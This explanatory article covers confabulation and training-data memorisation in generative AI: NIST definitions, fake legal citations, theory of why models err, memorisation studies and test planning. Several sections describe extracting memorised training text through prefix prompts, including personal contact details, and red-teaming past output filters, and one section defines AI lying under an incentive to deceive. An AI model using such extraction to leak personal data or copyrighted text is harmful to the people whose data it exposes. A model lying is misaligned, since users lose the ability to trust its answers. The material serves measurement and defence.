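# Confabulation and training-data memorisation in generative AI: definitions, tests and disclosure

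## What confabulation and memorisation are

Confabulation, which most people call hallucination, is output that a generative AI system presents confidently but that is false or contradicts the prompt or the system's earlier statements. For example, a chatbot confabulates when it cites a court decision that no court issued. A model has memorised a specific training sequence when it encodes that sequence and so gives it unusually high probability. A chatbot that prints a song's lyrics line by line from its training data has memorised them. Both failures can harm people who have never used the system.

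### How a language model produces text

Most research on the two failures concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until they encode much about which tokens tend to follow others.

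Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Neither assigning probabilities nor picking a token involves checking whether the resulting sentence is true.

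The model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks the next token. Many systems sample, meaning they draw the token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small differences that hardware and numerical precision can introduce. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and used greedy decoding. The model continued with verbatim text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

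A passage's generation probability is the chance that a model, given a prompt, outputs exactly that passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) computes it by multiplying together each token's probability, conditional on the text before it. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A 50-token passage comes out about once in 200 tries if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 60 times in 100 if every token has a probability of 0.99. A long passage with a high generation probability is therefore rare and calls for an explanation.

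Commercial products add other software to the model, including output filters, so a product may withhold a passage that its model has memorised.

### Where NIST places the two risks

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a volume on generative AI, AI 600-1, as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The volume is for voluntary use and lists confabulation as one of twelve risks. NIST defines confabulation as occurring when systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts". The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts what the system stated earlier in the same context.

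Under the wider wording, a summary can count as a confabulation even if every sentence in it is true, because the source document may not contain what the summary attributes to it. An answer of "I don't know" does not count, however unhelpful, because it makes no false claim. NIST also warns that a system's invented reasoning and citations can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

In a footnote, NIST records an objection from some commenters that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that in psychology a hallucination is a false perception. A program that prints a wrong date has not misperceived anything. The preferred word, "confabulation", is still partly open to the commenters' objection, because it began as a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give,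 without intent to deceive, to fill gaps in memory.

That clinical history comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which also shows how loosely researchers use these terms. Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

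Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST. They reserve it for a confident wrong answer that persists under every rephrasing, instruction and decoding setting they try. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. NIST's definition covers both kinds of error. For the same set of answers, the narrow definition will usually give a lower confabulation rate than NIST's. That rate also depends on how many variants the tester tries, because an extra variant can remove an error from the category but never add one.

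Memorisation is not one of the twelve risks NIST lists, but NIST discusses it under two of them. Under Data Privacy, it reports that language models under attack have revealed sensitive information from their training data, and adds that this may happen even with data present in only a few training samples. Under Intellectual Property, it notes that output containing memorised material could infringe copyright. Someone who plans tests by working down the list could easily overlook memorisation because it has no entry of its own.

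NIST's privacy category also includes cases in which a model combines scattered information to correctly infer a personal detail that was absent from its training data. This is not memorisation, because the model has not reproduced a training sequence, though the person concerned may see no difference.

### Errors of fact, errors against a document, and lies

Whether an answer is wrong depends on what the grader checks it against. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes factuality (agreement with the real world) from faithfulness (agreement with a given source). An output can meet either standard and fail the other.

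Suppose an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary stating that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine adds something the article does not contain. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the first summary as an example of an "intrinsic" error and the second as an example of an "extrinsic" error, two labels that recur in the research literature. The claim about China may well be true. If it is, a grader with a search engine would pass it, but a grader with only the article would mark it as unsupported. If the article is wrong and the summary repeats the mistake, the grader with the search engine would mark the claim as false and the grader with only the article would pass it.

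*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a May 2025 example of each kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt contained all the evidence needed. The same model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. Nothing in the prompt could have exposed this second error, so a grader would need an outside record.

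Lying differs from both confabulation and memorisation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also requires an incentive to deceive, such as an instruction to act as a salesperson who must sell a product by any means. The incentive matters because a model that answers a question wrongly in one phrasing and correctly in another has the answer available, in some sense, but may have had no reason to deceive. Kim and colleagues concede that it is also hard to establish from outside what a model "knows", so they test whether some rephrasing of the question produces the correct answer.

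NIST's definition of confabulation doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so a chatbot's deliberate falsehood would fit its wording. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong cannot distinguish lies from honest errors. To separate them, a tester has to choose questions that the model answers correctly when it has no incentive to deceive, and also ask the same questions with that incentive.

### Invented citations in court

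Court records document confabulation unusually well because judges write down what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had generated, complete with quotations. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public tracker of such cases, records that in June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

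According to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, New York judge Linda Kevins ruled in January 2026 that invented citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the reputations of judges falsely named as authors.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cited the tracker and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The quarterly numbers have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. When Robert's article appeared,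 a little over halfway through the fourth quarter, Charlotin had logged 117 cases for that quarter; at that pace the total would reach about 200. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

The count is a limited measure of how often AI systems confabulate. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the database misses errors that nobody noticed. His coverage is also strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Most importantly, the count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and got right. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

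Some legal confabulations are harder to catch than an invented case. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, separates fake citations from real cases that do not support the point. A fake citation is an error about the world that a lookup in a database of decisions can expose, but somebody has to read the decision to find a misstated case, which is an error against a document. Charlotin's entry for the *Mata* filing lists seven instances of misrepresented case law alongside the fabrications.

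### Memorising a fact, memorising a passage, reproducing a passage

In everyday speech, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has memorised something. Researchers usually mean something narrower. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual memorisation, in which a model can use a fact in new wording, from verbatim memorisation, in which it can reproduce the exact tokens of a training passage. Almost everyone wants models to be capable of factual memorisation, such as being able to explain why cats see well in the dark. The copyright and privacy problems come from verbatim memorisation, such as reciting several paragraphs of the article that contained the explanation.

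Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the conditions that favour word-for-word recall may not be the ones that help a model learn facts. They had GPT-4o write news stories, blog posts and other documents about fictional events, so that a model could learn the details only from those documents. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on the material, and tested whether the models could complete the last 50 tokens of a document and whether they could answer questions about the events. Accuracy on the questions improved least after training on structured lists of the fictional facts, and more after training on varied documents.

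Memorising a passage also differs from reproducing it. Memorisation is a property of the model. Lemley and Cooper compare it to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time, so one outcome is much more likely than the others, which remain possible. The most likely sequence can differ slightly from the original, say by a semicolon in place of a comma. Extraction means getting a model to output a sequence it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call it a "front-end" phenomenon because it describes how a model behaves in response to a specific prompt.

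Researchers cannot open a model and find a passage in its weights, so they usually study memorisation through extraction. If a model outputs a long and distinctive training passage that the prompt did not contain, the information must have come from the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats this argument as uncontroversial in machine learning. A failed extraction proves much less, because a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. The prompt must not contain the passage because a chatbot that repeats a paragraph the user has just pasted in is copying, and Cooper and colleagues point out that capable models do this equally well with text they never saw in training.

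### Accurate copies and invented details

Memorisation mainly harms people whose words or personal details ended up in the training data. When a model reproduces song lyrics, the harm falls on songwriters and publishers. A Munich court held in November 2025 that lyrics in ChatGPT's output infringed copyright. In a 2021 study, researchers extracted phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2. People exposed in this way may have no dealings with the AI company. NIST lists extortion and loss of dignity among the possible consequences.

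In both examples the output may be accurate, and accuracy is part of what makes a leaked phone number harmful. Confabulation and memorisation are separate failures, and a model can have either without the other. Kalai and colleagues mention a hypothetical model that only reproduces text from an error-free training set. It would never state a falsehood, but everything it produced would be a copy. Conversely, when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different, invented title.

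The failures can also coincide, since training data contains errors and a model may memorise a false sentence as readily as a true one. Personal details therefore need particular care. Suppose a chatbot gives a plausible phone number for a named person. If the number is correct and appears beside the name in the training data, the chatbot has probably memorised it. If the number is wrong, the chatbot has probably confabulated it, and it may belong to a stranger, who would then receive calls meant for the named person.

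## Why language models confabulate and memorise

Both failures begin in pretraining, when developers train a model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Developers then use post-training to teach the base model to follow instructions and state fewer falsehoods. Most products run on post-trained models, so testers can use an explanation that covers only base models to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate how many to expect.

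### Why true training data still leads to errors

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training data. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would push models towards error even if every training sentence were true. The article updates an argument that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025.

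An algorithm given millions of labelled pet photos can learn to tell cats from dogs, because they look different. No algorithm could learn to label each photo with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Kalai and colleagues compare spelling to the first task and rare facts to the second. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern a model could learn.

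The proof links writing text to judging it. Imagine a test in which a classifier must mark texts as valid or erroneous. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| as the number of valid texts, they prove that

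error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model outputs texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. It resembles the gap between a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain and the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

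The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If it rejects valid texts, the model has given low probabilities to things that people write. A calibrated model still produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution, and valid texts can account for only a little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

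A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the birthday is not in the training data, the classifier cannot pick out the right date, and its misclassification rate approaches one half. Doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100% for such birthdays.

### The singleton rate

Turning this into a prediction requires knowing what share of questions concern facts missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate that share from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the species in a naturalist's notebook appear only once, the forest probably holds many more that the naturalist has not seen.

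Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. A base model should then give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves a minimum of about 19%. With a million examples, the term containing N takes off nearly 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. The round figure of 20% therefore assumes a very large training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, some calibrated algorithm has an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so no argument could raise the minimum by much.

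In the theory, singletons are used to estimate how many people the model never saw, not to identify which answers will be wrong. A model could get every birthday it saw once right and still err on the people it never saw. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up. Albert Einstein's birthday counts for far more than that of someone who appears in a single obituary, so a test only about obscure people should produce a higher error rate than the bound suggests.

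The theorem assumes that each fact has one wording, that the training text is free of errors, and that training examples resemble the questions users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that answers follow no pattern, and models could make fewer errors where a pattern exists. For example, a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, but not their birthday.

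Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the predicted relationship, with the error rate rising roughly linearly as the share of facts seen only once in training increased. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training data can predict a model's error rate if the model is well enough calibrated. Outside testers rarely have those statistics, because developers of commercial models seldom release their training data.

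The bound is also only a minimum. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of confabulation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which the model receives as four tokens rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Other errors arise because a question differs from anything in the training data, or because no feasible computation could answer it, as with a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message.

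### What the bound does not show

Some people have read this work as a proof that confabulation is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), encouraged that reading with its title, and its version of the bound did not allow for prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) separates that paper's claim that calibrated models must make some errors from its claim that they must make them at roughly a given rate. It also points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one form of the 2023 bound becomes empty once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

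Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A system that consults a fixed list of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know" would never confabulate. The bound allows this because the system would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, abstaining far more often than the training text does. Post-training can move a model in this direction. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterwards.

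The theorem therefore still holds if a finished model gets 5% of obscure birthdays wrong, and a developer cannot use it to excuse a model that gets 40% wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing over abstaining. A model does not need to be large to abstain well. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate whether its answer is right.

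### How a model comes to answer instead of abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definitive answer and questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. Just before each model produced its first token, the researchers compared its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

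The gap between the scores was usually smaller or negative for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal activity carried information about whether a question had an answer. But the scores favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the components of each layer add their outputs to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and identified those that mattered for the decision to answer or abstain, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that favour answering tended to sit in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. By the time the later components acted, their contribution was often too small to reverse the running total.

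Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the unsupported answers. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, far more responses switched from abstention to an answer than the other way round, which doesn't fit a simple opposition between the two groups. They conclude that the answer-favouring components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

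A small classifier that read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to answer. This suggests that many unsupported answers occur because the model fails to use information it already contains. However, the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as those about obscure birthdays, so the mechanism may not explain the errors that the singleton rate predicts.

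### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) report the best-known measurements of what drives memorisation. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given a prefix, produced exactly the next 50 tokens. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared only a few times in the training data were rarely extractable, and the share rose steadily with the number of copies. For the largest model, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%.

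Better general prediction does not explain these results. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on different data, completed only about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The percentages overstate how much of the training data the models memorised, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose many repeated passages for their sample. They estimated that at least 1% of the whole dataset could be extracted from the 6-billion-parameter model.

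Prompt length differs from the other two factors because the tester chooses it. A longer prefix reveals more of what the model has memorised without changing the model, so extraction rates are comparable only if the prefixes were the same length. Model size is also an unreliable basis for comparing different model families. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family memorised a smaller share of the same text than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether OPT's developers had curated their data more carefully or had trained on a somewhat different mix.

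These studies observed models that others had already trained, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself. A sentence may be extractable because it is simple rather than because it was repeated often. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training their own models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the data. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer options for the smaller datasets.

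Their results show that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once among 100 billion tokens is memorised more strongly than the same password among 500 billion. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and never again. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early. Their largest training set is much smaller than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, so the size of these effects in commercial models is uncertain.

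### What removing duplicates changed

Web data contains many copies, such as syndicated news stories, software licences and pages generated from templates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes two ways to find them. One searches for any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The other looks for whole documents that are nearly identical, such as holiday advertisements that differ only in airport names. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, one group of near-duplicates contained more than 250,000 documents.

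The researchers then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original and the cleaned data and had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the output tokens were part of passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. With either method of cleaning, the share fell below 0.2%, and the models predicted new text about as well or better. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) gives one reason the effect was so large. It found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises faster than the number of copies in the training data.

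Deduplication does not prevent all memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing exact duplicates cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times. It did not help with passages that appeared hundreds of times, probably because the software missed some variants. A developer's statement that it deduplicated its data is therefore weak evidence that its model has not memorised the most widely copied texts, such as famous speeches and song lyrics.

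### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much training data a model can memorise in total. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. If a trained model predicts a sequence well enough that only 100 more bits are needed to specify it, the model has memorised the other 604.

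As the datasets grew, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Such a model could memorise only a small part of its training data word for word. This is a long extrapolation, however, because the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters.

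The figure also depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Limited capacity may also contribute to confabulation, since a smaller model has room for fewer facts.

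The average extraction rate across the training data is a poor guide to whether any one passage can be extracted. When Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, the extraction rate fell as the dataset grew, until it matched the rate for text that the models had never seen. They attribute the remaining successful extractions to ordinary prediction. This result is compatible with the extraction of passages from famous books, because those passages appear in many places, unlike ordinary web pages.

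### Whether learning requires memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that discarding details that appear only once in the training data can make a model less accurate, even when it has little room to store them. For example, when an algorithm learns to label photographs of birds, common species may appear thousands of times and many rare ones only once. A lone photograph may show an uncommon kind of bird that will appear again, in which case memorising its label will help, or it may be an oddity that never recurs. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the most accurate algorithm has to memorise both.

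Feldman counts a label as memorised if the algorithm labels an example correctly after training on it, but probably would not have otherwise. In a worked example with 50,000 data points and a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the points appear once. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which is about 15%. Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for rare groups.

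The argument concerns labels, and a model can remember that a photograph shows a wren without being able to reproduce the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports supporting experiments on images and language but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. These results give developers a reason to want models to retain rare facts, but they do not show that a useful language model must be able to recite the documents in which those facts appeared.

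### How repetition links the two failures

A base model tends to confabulate when most facts of a given kind appear once or not at all in its training data, and to memorise passages that appear many times. For example, it is likely to make up a date when asked for a birthday printed in only one local obituary, while a lyric copied across thousands of websites can probably be extracted from it. Carlini and colleagues found exceptions. Their largest model could complete some rare passages, mostly because they were easy to predict, and got some passages with thousands of copies slightly wrong.

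A remedy for one failure can therefore worsen the other. In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases but worsened calibration. Extra weight works much like extra copies, so weighting real documents this way could make them easier to extract.

The conflict is only partial, because a fact can recur in different wording. If a hundred newspapers report an election result in their own words, a filter that removes copied text would leave most of those reports in place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with fictional events also suggest that the conflict is partial, since models learned the facts better from varied documents than from bare lists. A developer who removes copies but keeps independent accounts may be able to reduce memorisation without increasing confabulation,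 although the 2021 deduplication study did not test how its filters affected factual accuracy.

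## Planning the tests

The rate of confabulation or reproduced training text that a tester measures depends partly on which version of the system they test, which prompts they use, how many they use, and what they decide beforehand to count as a failure. NIST's AI 600-1 is a useful starting point because it suggests actions as well as listing risks.

### The actions NIST suggests

NIST gives each action a code. Codes that begin with "MS" belong to Measure, one of the four functions in its risk framework. The others are Govern, Map and Manage. Six of the MS actions directly concern confabulation and memorisation.

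| Action | What NIST suggests | Risks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.3-002 | Use empirically validated methods to evaluate claims about what a model can do | Confabulation; Information Security |
| MS-2.5-001 | Do not extrapolate from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments | Human-AI Configuration; Confabulation |
| MS-2.5-003 | Check the sources and citations in a system's output | Confabulation |
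| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team the system for output of training data and disclosure of personal, confidential or copyrighted information | Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Intellectual Property |
| MS-2.10-003 | Verify deduplication of the training data, particularly synthetic data | Harmful Bias and Homogenization |
| MS-2.13-001 | Show that each metric measures the intended concept, and document its bias and variance | Confabulation; Information Integrity; Harmful Bias and Homogenization |

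Under MS-2.3-002, a buyer told that a new model "almost never hallucinates" would ask how the developer measured this and whether anyone had checked the method, for instance by comparing an automated grader's marks with an expert's. MS-2.5-001 warns against judging a system by a few questions that a colleague tried. NIST applies the same caution to professional licensing exams, because a good score on a test designed for people does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession.

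Following NIST's MS-2.5-003 requires checking whether each cited document exists and whether it supports the claim. NIST suggests doing this before release and continuing afterwards.

MS-2.10-001 covers red-teaming, a structured attempt to find a system's flaws. Outsiders can do this, but they can't act on MS-2.10-003, which covers deduplication, without access to the training data. A customer can only ask the developer how it removed duplicates. Even a good answer offers limited reassurance, because deduplication can miss variants of widely copied passages.

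MS-2.13-001 concerns construct validity, which is whether a metric measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a test that counts "I don't know" as an error does not measure confabulation.

The risk labels are a poor guide to memorisation. NIST places MS-2.10-001 and MS-2.10-003 under the heading of privacy risk but labels neither "Data Privacy", so a tester who searches for that label will miss both.

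None of the six actions includes a pass mark. In a separate action, GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that organisations set their own minimum thresholds and use them when deciding whether to release a system. The volume is voluntary, and NIST says that not every action applies to every organisation. A buyer therefore cannot infer a product's error rate from a vendor's statement that it follows AI 600-1. The buyer also needs to know the vendor's threshold and whether the vendor chose it before seeing the results.

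### Whether AI 600-1 is still current

In mid-2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 version of AI 600-1. NIST also announced there that it was revising the framework itself, which dates from January 2023.

NIST has since begun to rename and renumber its AI publications. In November 2026, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) updated an older NIST report on attacks against AI systems. The new draft is numbered SP 2400-102 and refers to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI. The draft that accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is in the same series.

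As of early December 2026, AI 600-1 does not appear to have a counterpart in the new series. Anyone who cites one of its actions should give the document's number and date, because the action codes follow the parent framework's numbering and a revision could change them.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

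The draft follows the order in which testers work. They define their objective, select benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. Defining the objective first helps testers avoid choosing a benchmark just because it is well known. For example, a law firm that wants to know whether a chatbot invents court decisions will learn little from a general trivia test, however carefully it runs the test.

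NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research into AI agents, argues that accuracy alone is not enough. For example, of two systems that are both 90% accurate, one may fail the same questions on every run, while the other fails different questions each time. Users can learn to avoid the first system's errors, but not the second's.

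Organisations that find no existing benchmark to suit their needs can consult another NIST draft, AI 200-2, released in August 2026. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital, for example, could use the method to design a test of patient-record summaries.

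A tester who wants to carry out MS-2.10-001 will not find a detailed procedure in either benchmark draft, since neither is a guide to red-teaming. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of AI measurement bodies, does not provide one either. It covers how to run automated evaluations but explicitly excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results.

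### Choosing the system and its settings

Testing a finished product shows what users receive, including the effects of output filters, search tools and the developer's hidden instructions. Filters may block a memorised passage, so such a test can't establish that the model has not memorised it. Testing the model without these additions gives better evidence about memorisation, but may overstate how much users can extract. A base model's error rate is a poor guide to how often a product confabulates if the developer has trained it to abstain. Developers update products, so the tester should record the exact version and the date.

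Turning search off makes a factual test closed-book, so the result depends on what the model learned in training and whether it abstains when it cannot answer correctly. With search on, a wrong answer may also come from a bad source or a misreading. In a memorisation test, a chatbot with search may copy a song's lyrics from a website it has just opened, so its output does not show that the lyrics are in the weights.

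Many models let the user set the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. More reasoning can help when the prompt contains everything needed, as with counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It's less likely to help with a birthday that was never in the training data, although the extra steps may help the model abstain. A figure that a developer reports for the highest setting may not apply to a product that defaults to a lower one.

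Two testers who ask the same model identical questions can also report different hallucination rates if their instructions differ, because "Answer only if you are sure" encourages the model to abstain, while "Give your best guess" discourages it. Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it may miss errors that appear when the product samples its answers.

### Choosing the prompts

NIST's November 2025 pilot report, AI 700-2, separates model testing, which uses prompts written in advance, from red-teaming, in which human testers try to get past an application's guardrails. Results from the two should stay separate. Suppose a system fails on 1% of 900 ordinary prompts and 40% of 100 adversarial ones. The combined failure rate is 4.9%, which is not the rate that either ordinary users or attackers would see, and it would change if the tester altered the mix of prompts.

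The choice of red-teamers affects what they find. NIST describes exercises with members of the public, subject experts or both, and exercises in which AI systems work alongside people. A publisher's archivist may know which passages to look for, while a security specialist may know more ways around a filter. NIST also suggests verifying that red-teamers did not help develop the model they are testing, and documenting the instructions they receive.

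Prompts from usage logs reflect what people ask about and how they write, including their spelling mistakes. But these prompts seldom come with a known answer, and they may contain personal information. Conversations in which users reported a problem contain more failures than a random sample would.

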